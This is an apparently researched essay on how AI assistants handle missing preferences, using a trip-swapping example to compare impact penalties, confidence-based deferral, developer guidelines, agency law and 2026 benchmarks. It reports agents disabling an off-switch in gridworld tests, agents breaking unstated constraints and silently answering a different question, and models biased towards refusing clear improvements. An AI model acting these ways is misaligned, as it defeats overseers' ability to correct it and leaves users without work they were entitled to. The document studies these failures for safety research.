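For the trip, we can use the traveller's two weightings as the other goals. Suppose the offer is about to lapse and the traveller could not buy the booking back. Doing nothing scores 5 under each weighting, a total of 10. Swapping changes the scores by 1.5 and 0.5, a total of 2, so the penalty is λ × 2/10, or 0.2λ. With the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used as a default, the assistant swaps if that adds more than about 0.13 to its task reward. An inert assistant would refuse to swap however large the reward was.

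The method also penalises changes that the inertia rule would require. The (6, 5.5) trip is better than the booking under both weightings, but switching to it changes the scores by 0.85 and 0.65, which incurs a penalty of 0.15λ. Holding both trips at once, as cautious deferral recommends, incurs the same penalty, so the method discourages hoarding.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in what an agent can achieve, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain. They tested this in five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An agent that planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests. A version that penalised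 only losses disabled the off-switch, and so did one that compared the effects of its actions only one step ahead. In an example where the only other goal is staying switched on, looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, while counting the full effect would give 250.

As few as five random goals could be enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. That is plausible when a machine breaks, because the damage hinders almost every plan that needs the machine. It is less true of an unranked trade-off, where a change that helps one aim harms another.

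Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a penalty based on a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in more complex settings, with modest overhead. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts the penalty for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world, by measuring changes in what they expect. In Nayebi's design, deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth all take priority over low impact, which takes priority over the task.

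None of this resolves what an assistant should do about a missing preference. The formula requires a task reward, and when a traveller has no exchange rate between money and comfort, somebody has to make one up to calculate the reward for (8, 3). The agent may also do nothing if λ is too high. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer reach any other goal and its reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, that reward was negative, and the agent never finished its task.

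### Letting the stakes set the standard

Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, illustrates deferral with a secretary who makes many decisions for her boss without consulting him but refuses to make others in his absence. In Hill's theory, more important decisions require more confidence in the preferences behind them, and a person who lacks that confidence should defer if possible.

Hill represents confidence by nested sets of rankings. The smallest set contains the rankings a person finds most plausible, and each larger set adds less plausible ones. The importance of a decision and the person's cautiousness determine which set applies. The person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as all the others by every ranking in that set.

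Suppose the traveller finds equal weights on cheapness and comfort most plausible, and other weights less plausible the further they are from 0.5. The booking scores 5 under every weighting, and the (8, 3) swap might compare with it as follows:

| Trip | Weights on cheapness that must agree | Lowest score of (8, 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day trip | 0.48 to 0.52 | 5.4 | Swap |
| Week's holiday | 0.42 to 0.58 | 5.1 | Swap |
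| Honeymoon | 0.3 to 0.7 | 4.5 | Don't swap without asking |

An inert assistant would refuse all three swaps. Under Hill's rule, therefore, a single unlikely weighting can block fewer small improvements. The rule also prevents the series of bad swaps that coin tosses allow, because every range in the table includes 0.5 and no swap can lower the score at that weight. But a traveller who leans towards comfort loses inertia's guarantee, because the score at a weight of 0.3 can now fall.

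To use the rule, an assistant needs to know the order in which the traveller ranks the weightings by plausibility, but not their probabilities. If the traveller regards every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 as equally acceptable, there is only one set, and the assistant should refuse the swap even for a day trip. The rule therefore helps most when the traveller has a weak or half-formed preference, and doesn't help when they have none.

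The assistant also needs to know the stakes. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, applies the same idea to uncertain beliefs. Someone draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls 15 times, putting it back each time, and gets nine black balls. A bet on the next draw pays $15 for black and loses $10 for white, so it is favourable if the chance of black is above 40 per cent. Hill thinks it reasonable to accept this bet but to have no preference about one that pays $1.5 million and loses $1 million. Bewley's theory doesn't allow this for someone who values each dollar equally, because the same probabilities favour both bets.

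Hill lists five ways to measure stakes and doesn't choose between them. One uses the worst possible outcome, and another uses the largest difference between the options. Choosing between two £5,000 honeymoons that differ only in the airport transfer is minor if stakes are measured by the difference, but may be major if they are measured by the worst outcome, such as a missed flight. An assistant can also misjudge the stakes because it doesn't know what a trip is for. A £60 hotel room looks unimportant unless the assistant knows that the traveller's father is dying in the hospital next door.

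Another fault is that small decisions can add up to a large one. Hill accepts that a person might take each of many small bets but have no preference about taking all of them together. A travel company could exploit this by splitting the honeymoon swap into 20 steps, each adding 0.15 points for cheapness and removing 0.1 for comfort. If the assistant treated each step as minor, it would accept them all and arrive at (8, 3). It could prevent this by measuring the stakes from the last trip the traveller approved.

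Designers should not make an assistant hold back just because a decision is important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting had no material benefit and cost them money. The effect did not depend on how much the options conflicted, except when one option was clearly dominant. An assistant that copied this habit might put off swapping a (5, 5) honeymoon for a (7, 4.8) one, which is much cheaper but slightly less comfortable. Under Hill's rule it would make the swap, because every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7 favours it.

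In the model in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill, 2015), a person who isn't confident enough to decide defers only if the penalty for deciding anyway is greater than the penalty for deferring, and otherwise acts on a best guess. Suppose the assistant assigns a penalty of 1 point to deciding about the honeymoon without enough confidence. If the penalty for asking is 0.3 points, it asks. If the penalty is 2 points, it uses the most plausible weight, 0.5, and swaps, because (8, 3) then scores 5.5. For Hill, the penalty for deciding without confidence is psychological. Software has no such discomfort, so a designer would have to choose the number, and a low one would turn the rule into a fixed weight of 0.5.

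If nobody is available to ask, the assistant could also judge each trip by its lowest score in the wider range, which here means keeping the booking. Hill's 2016 paper calls this respecting confidence, as opposed to going on hunches, and suggests that a doctor choosing a treatment might respect confidence while a general in battle might go on hunches. Going on a hunch is harder to justify for an assistant, because the hunch is about what someone else finds plausible.

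### Making a change that the principal can undo

An English judge must reach a verdict even in a very difficult case, but can declare the case fit for appeal. Hill describes this as the closest thing to deferral for someone who is obliged to decide. An assistant could do something similar by making the (8, 3) swap before the offer lapses, telling the traveller that the argument for it depends on how much comfort matters, and explaining how to reverse it.

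Suppose again that the traveller has a fixed weight on cheapness that is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. Let v be the chance that the traveller reviews the swap while it is still reversible. The average score is then 5.5 + 0.25v. This is the same formula as for swapping unless the traveller objects, but v is usually higher than the chance of a reply before the offer lapses. A traveller on a plane tonight may miss that deadline but still have the rest of the week to cancel. If v is 90 per cent, the average is about 5.73, compared with 5 for an inert assistant, which would have lost the offer.

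These figures apply only if reversing the swap fully restores the original trip. Suppose the fare has risen since, so the original trip now scores (3, 5). With a weight of 0.3 on cheapness, it is worth 4.4 and the new trip 4.5. A traveller who would have refused the swap now has no reason to reverse it, and the assistant may mistake this for approval. The assistant should check in advance what the traveller would get back, including the price, the seat and the right to cancel. Holding both bookings until the review is over is safer than relying on buying one back.

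Other people's plans are harder to restore. If the assistant moves a meeting and moves it back an hour later, the calendar looks the same, but a colleague may already have given up a train ticket. As the off-switch test suggests and Turner and colleagues point out, an agent must remain able to pursue the corrected goal, and people must also remain able to make the correction. A traveller who can undo the swap only through the assistant depends on its cooperation. The assistant should also look beyond its next step, because a swap that is reversible today may be final when the cancellation period ends on Friday.

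Reversing the swap should not restore everything, however. If the assistant has since corrected a misspelt name on the ticket, that correction should stay. And if the assistant makes a second change before the traveller has reviewed the first, the traveller needs to be able to return to either the original booking or the trip in between. Otherwise a company could lead the assistant from (5, 5) to (8, 3) and then to (4.8, 4.8), and undoing the last change would return the traveller only to (8, 3), not to (5, 5).

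A reversible change can still become permanent if nobody reviews it. Once the cancellation period ends, the (8, 3) trip is the new status quo, and the conflict between weightings that made the swap hard to justify also makes it hard to reverse. Nayebi proves that people benefit on average from agents built to the design described above, but the proof assumes an overseer who stops the agent whenever acting looks worse than stopping. Few people watch their assistants that closely. If an assistant makes 20 reversible changes a week and its principal reviews 80 per cent of them, about 200 a year will become permanent without review.

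Even a careful review may change nothing if the preference is missing. A traveller who cannot rank the two trips had no reason to leave the first and has none to go back to it. They may well keep whichever trip the assistant chose, in which case the assistant has made an arbitrary choice and the traveller has merely approved it.

One remedy is to make the change expire unless the traveller confirms it. The assistant holds both trips and returns to the original on Friday if it hears nothing. At the earlier odds, this scores 5 + 0.75v on average. If v is 90 per cent, that is about 5.68, only 0.05 less than making the swap permanent by default, but if v is 50 per cent, the gap grows to 0.25. In exchange, a traveller who doesn't reply keeps the trip they had booked. This works for hotel rooms and software settings, which an assistant can hold or restore, but not for an email that someone has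 already read.

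## What do AI assistants do now when instructions are silent?

Developers publish instructions for their models, including how to handle incomplete requests. They mostly want the model to make a sensible guess on small matters and ask before acting on serious ones. In tests, AI agents guess or press on far more often than they ask, even when a wrong guess ruins the task.

### What developers tell their models to do

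Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies heavily on Claude making reasonable assumptions. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and should meet standards that people expect but rarely state. For example, someone who asks for help with a program probably doesn't want it rewritten in a different programming language. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

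Waiting for a reply on a long task wastes time, so the constitution says Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question and carrying on with other work, or making choices that are visible and easy to reverse. A pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step. If another AI agent without the power to approve an action reports that someone has approved it, Claude should treat that as a report, not as approval, and should check it if the action could do serious or permanent harm.

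The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives similar advice for conversations. The assistant should usually attempt the request and state its assumptions, but ask first if a wrong guess would have serious consequences. When it acts on the world, it should limit side effects and tell the user about them, especially before steps that are hard to reverse. If the user's goals are unclear, it should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misreading low.

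Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's report that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

In the traveller's case, the assistant could swap a (5, 5) booking for a cheaper, less comfortable (8, 3) trip. If the traveller can cancel the new trip and get the old one back, Anthropic's and OpenAI's instructions both allow the assistant to make the swap and report it. If the old booking could not be recovered, both favour asking first. When nobody can reply, OpenAI's advice on irreversible costs comes close to inertia, although letting a good offer lapse can also be irreversible. Microsoft's rule about failing a task also favours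 inaction, but it applies when a rule blocks the task, not when the traveller's values don't rank the two trips. None of these instructions amounts to the full inertia rule, which would keep the old booking even if it could easily be restored.

Courts have long dealt with human agents in a similar position. In the English case *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and added that 50 tons more or less would not matter. The agents could get only about 400 tons and shipped that amount, which the merchant refused. The House of Lords sided with the agents because they had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of an unclear order. The Court of Appeal qualified this in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), saying that an agent who can see that an instruction is ambiguous may have to ask what it means, since modern communications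 make this easy. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* likewise bases an agent's authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants at the time of acting.

By these standards, guessing is harder to excuse in software that can send a question in seconds than in a sugar buyer who depended on the post. But the law on ambiguous instructions presumes that the principal meant something. If the traveller has no view on how much comfort is worth, no reasonable reading of the instructions can reveal one.

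### What agents do when part of a task is missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. It used seven versions of each of 48 computing tasks, such as setting access permissions on a directory or transcribing audio. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete request was to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal was a request for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file but not what to produce.

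Five models attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory), for a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent had finished the intended task and whether it had obeyed the constraints in the complete version, including any the agent never saw. Nobody answered any questions an agent asked.

| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
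|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last two rows matter most for an assistant with access to someone's accounts. Agents finished about as many tasks without the constraints as with them, but every agent that finished had broken at least one. This shows that they treated silence as permission, though not necessarily recklessly, since nobody had told them the rules. The task designers had also supplied tools that broke the hidden constraints, so we can't infer from these figures how often an agent would overstep in an ordinary office. By contrast, the robot that Zhang and colleagues designed treats every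 feature the user has not mentioned as locked.

When the context was unclear, the agents seem to have searched for it. They used an average of 67,000 more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, than they did on complete tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used some of these to find and compare possible data sources. Searching is sensible if the answer is in a file somewhere.

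Agents rarely asked. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth, NullClaw. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so a company could change how often its assistant asks without changing the model.

The researchers estimated how much the questions could help by taking each run in which an agent asked one and replacing its result with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about them. An agent can finish a task without knowing that a rule exists, whereas it can tell that it is stuck when it has no goal.

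The same agent also got different results when it repeated an incomplete task. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, for example, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9 per cent of the incomplete tasks, but all three times on only 11.0 per cent. Some of this variation may come from the agent filling the same gap in different ways, which would be a form of arbitrary picking. Ordinary errors would also make results vary, and the figures do not separate the two.

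### Asking, assuming and not noticing

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, directly examined whether deep research agents notice gaps in their instructions, which a success rate does not show. These agents search the web and write long reports with citations. The team first collected questions from three junior researchers who had used such an agent for two weeks, rewording their questions until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version contained something new. The junior researchers had most often left out the scope of the question, then a technical term, then a preference about the answer.

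The study then removed these kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. For example, one question about note-taking software lost its request for a detailed comparison of each plug-in's strengths and weaknesses. Three agents answered the altered questions, and a language model sorted their responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the missing information. The model's labels agreed almost perfectly with those of human readers on a sample of 192 responses.

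When only the preferences were missing, the agents asked in at most 2.1 per cent of cases on any benchmark. They stated an assumption in 4 to 38 per cent and did not notice the gap in 62 to 96 per cent. When everything was removed at once, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13 to 18 per cent of cases, but the other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, still asked in 2 per cent or less.

Failing to notice missing preferences may not matter much. Removing preferences significantly lowered the score for answering the original question in only four of nine comparisons, whereas removing everything lowered it by 26 to 65 per cent. A user who doesn't mind how a report compares two plug-ins doesn't need to be asked about it, but the agent behaves in much the same way when the user does mind.

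The agents also filled gaps in ways that a reader could easily miss. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, an agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Yet across the study, the share of citations that supported the claims did not fall significantly. A user could check every reference in such a report and still not realise that the agent had answered a different question.

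Stating an assumption should make this easier to catch. But in three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that didn't. Wen and colleagues plausibly suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, where a guess is more likely to be wrong. If so, stating the assumption didn't make the answer worse, and the user is still better off seeing it.

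### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that does ask may ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how useful an answer is at different points in a task. They gave agents 84 tasks with some information removed and prevented them from asking for it. A message supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps the task normally took. The message read like an afterthought, for example a user remembering to mention that the file should be in a different format.

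The table shows how often an agent solved a task at least once in three attempts, for two of the three sets of tasks.

| What was missing | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input data, short tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
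| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On the short tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through was little better than never learning it. By then the agent had built on its own guess, so any correction had to undo that work. Late answers helped more in code repair, even after 90 per cent of the steps. This contradicts the abstract, which states that an answer past the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little. In the third set, simulated office work, the agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference.

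In a separate test, three models could ask questions at any point during 100 office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude's came at 50 per cent, which is late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11 per cent. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how any current assistant behaves.

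### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that telling a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask when a request was unclear worked badly. They gave it questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. For example, a question might not name a year when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model never asked for clarification under one prompt and always asked under another, which told it to ask first. When it could choose at each turn, it asked for clarification on 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones.

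Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards the model separately for knowing when to ask and for asking something useful. The usefulness of a question is the amount by which the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the model can't raise its reward by changing its own estimates. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 80 per cent, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the method multiplies this by 0.3 to get a reward of about 0.42. The model also gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear question directly.

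After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3 per cent of ambiguous questions and 26.0 per cent of clear ones, and its answers were far more accurate than with any of the prompts. That may still be too often for an everyday assistant. Only about 16 per cent of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, so out of every 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

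A reply can also be informative without changing what the agent should do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but would not help choose a flight, whereas asking about a deadline for arrival would. Their method therefore rewards a question for improving the result:

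value of asking = average result after asking − average result of carrying on.

To measure this, the researchers ran the same agent many times from the same point in a conversation, sometimes making it ask a particular question and sometimes letting it continue without intervention. A second, smaller model learned to predict the difference, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero. The calculation resembles the earlier one for the traveller's assistant, except that the system learns the values from experience. It has to keep learning them because the gain from asking rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it gets better at managing without them.

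With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its largest lead over the best rival method was 13.2 percentage points, on travel tasks. After training, the agent also did better than the original model even without the second model that signals when to ask.

### Hidden answers and missing ones

In all these clarification tests, the information the agent needs exists, but the agent hasn't been given it. The experimenters either removed something from a complete request or gave a simulated user a definite goal, then checked whether the agent recovered it. The tests therefore don't show what agents do when the principal's preferences don't rank the options.

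In AM-Bench, an agent asked for a suitable summary failed if it wrote anything other than the line count the benchmark's designers had in mind. A real user happy with any suitable summary might have accepted its work. The low success rates therefore show how badly agents guess a hidden intention, but they may understate how often agents would satisfy a user with no particular result in mind.

The training methods have the same gap. CIGAsk needs a correct answer to calculate its reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, similarly reward a question for bringing a model's estimate of the customer's goal closer to the true one. In simulated shops and airlines, training a model this way cut the number of times it asked from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised its average success rate from 14.9 to 17.8 per cent. But the simulated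 customer always has a goal. If a traveller's values permit both trips, there is no true goal to compare the estimate with, so the reward is undefined.

A model trained in this way might learn to assume that its principal has a preference about everything the instructions leave out, and so mistake an offhand reply for a fixed preference. None of the experiments described here tested this.

Another training method might teach a model not to ask about things the user hasn't decided. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about incomplete bug reports. Its questions helped a coding agent fix about as many bugs as GPT-5's did, with an average of 3.0 questions per report instead of 5.1. Part of the improvement came from avoiding questions that users couldn't answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable only if the complete report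 contained the answer. This makes sense for a question about an error message the user never saw, but it also makes a question about something the user hasn't decided unanswerable, so the model would learn not to ask it. The coding agent would then make the decision itself, and the user might never know there had been a choice.

Some preferences in the conversations that Wen and colleagues collected may not have existed at first. The junior researchers reworded their questions after reading an answer, and some may have realised only then that they wanted, say, a comparison of methods. The study records these additions as information that the first question had omitted. To tell new preferences from unstated ones, someone would have had to ask the researchers beforehand whether they had a view.

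### Inaction when moral views conflict

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models prefer inaction for its own sake. It comes closer to silent preferences because it deliberately uses moral dilemmas on which different ethical theories disagree. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must say whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In a second version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the model must say whether the driver should object.

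A model that thinks the deer should die answers yes to the first question and no to the second, while a model that thinks the deer should live answers no and then yes. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, and its answers have only the driver's inaction in common. The researchers call this omission bias, and they count two yes answers as action bias.

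They built 218 such pairs and tested eight models, which had to answer yes or no.

| Model | No both times | Yes both times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least omission bias but the most action bias. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered no both times in 6 to 25 per cent of cases. Most of these models are well behind the current ones.

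Asking the models to reason step by step cut the average rate of omission bias from 30 to 14 per cent, but raised action bias from 6 to 14 per cent. Asking them to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma before answering unexpectedly raised omission bias to 57 per cent. The researchers suggest that a model that settles on inaction early then produces reasons to support it.

But answering no both times may not always be a bias. Lee and colleagues selected the dilemmas by having a language model answer each one from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. They kept a dilemma only if the model's answers consistently favoured an outcome from at least one standpoint and consistently opposed it from at least one other. Suppose an assistant's principal takes all five standpoints seriously and has no way to rank them, so that each works like an admissible weighting.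 The principal's preferences then don't rank the options in any of the test's dilemmas. If the status quo is whatever will happen when the driver does nothing, an assistant that followed the inertia rule perfectly would answer no to all 436 questions and get an omission bias score of 100 per cent.

The dilemmas that the researchers left out offer a partial check. They had no such clash between standpoints, so inertia gives less reason to do nothing in both versions. In a random sample of them, the eight models still answered no both times in about 12 per cent of cases on average, compared with 30 per cent for the dilemmas in the test. Models therefore lean towards inaction more when ethical views conflict, as they would under the inertia rule, but they sometimes choose it without such a conflict too. Neither figure shows that a model is following a rule, because a model that was unsure would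 produce the same pattern.

### Why a bias towards inaction is not the inertia rule

The inertia rule still requires an assistant to make clear improvements, but an assistant biased towards inaction may refuse to make them. To tell the rule from the bias, a test needs to include clear improvements as well as hard choices.

Such a test might use the trips. The (6, 5.5) trip beats the traveller's (5, 5) booking under every weighting, while the (8, 3) trip is unranked against the booking. Suppose the company either offers one of these trips or announces that it will switch the traveller to that trip tonight unless the assistant objects. As before, the status quo is whatever happens if the assistant does nothing.

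| Question to the assistant | Inertia rule | Pure bias towards inaction | Fixed weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (6, 5.5)? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stop the switch to (6, 5.5)? | No | No | No |
| Accept (8, 3)? | No | No | Yes |
| Stop the switch to (8, 3)? | No | No | No |

Only the first question distinguishes the inertia rule from the bias. An assistant that refuses (6, 5.5) leaves the traveller with a more expensive and less comfortable trip, which no view about the value of comfort could justify. The third question distinguishes inertia from a fixed weight. Both questions work only if we know which weightings the traveller permits, and OMIT does not try to establish this for anyone.

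*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for 30 biases of judgment, including status quo bias. Each model answered the same question with and without a detail that might sway it, choosing from 11 options between 0 and 100 per cent. *CogBias* counted an answer as biased if the detail moved it by more than 10 percentage points. Overall, 19.8 per cent of answers were biased by this measure. That average also covers other biases, such as those involving sunk costs and misleading starting figures, so we can't tell from it how strongly the models favour the status quo.

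Developers who try to correct these biases risk making their models worse. Telling the models to judge only by the facts improved their answers to some other kinds of question, but made them about 4 percentage points less accurate on this group. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it works, reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent, averaged over all the kinds of bias studied. But using it against biases of judgment lowered Qwen's performance on unrelated tests by as much as 19 points.

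A developer who wants an inert assistant also has to choose carefully which refusals to correct. If training penalises every refusal, the assistant may learn to accept both (6, 5.5), as it should, and (8, 3), and so start settling the traveller's trade-offs on its own.
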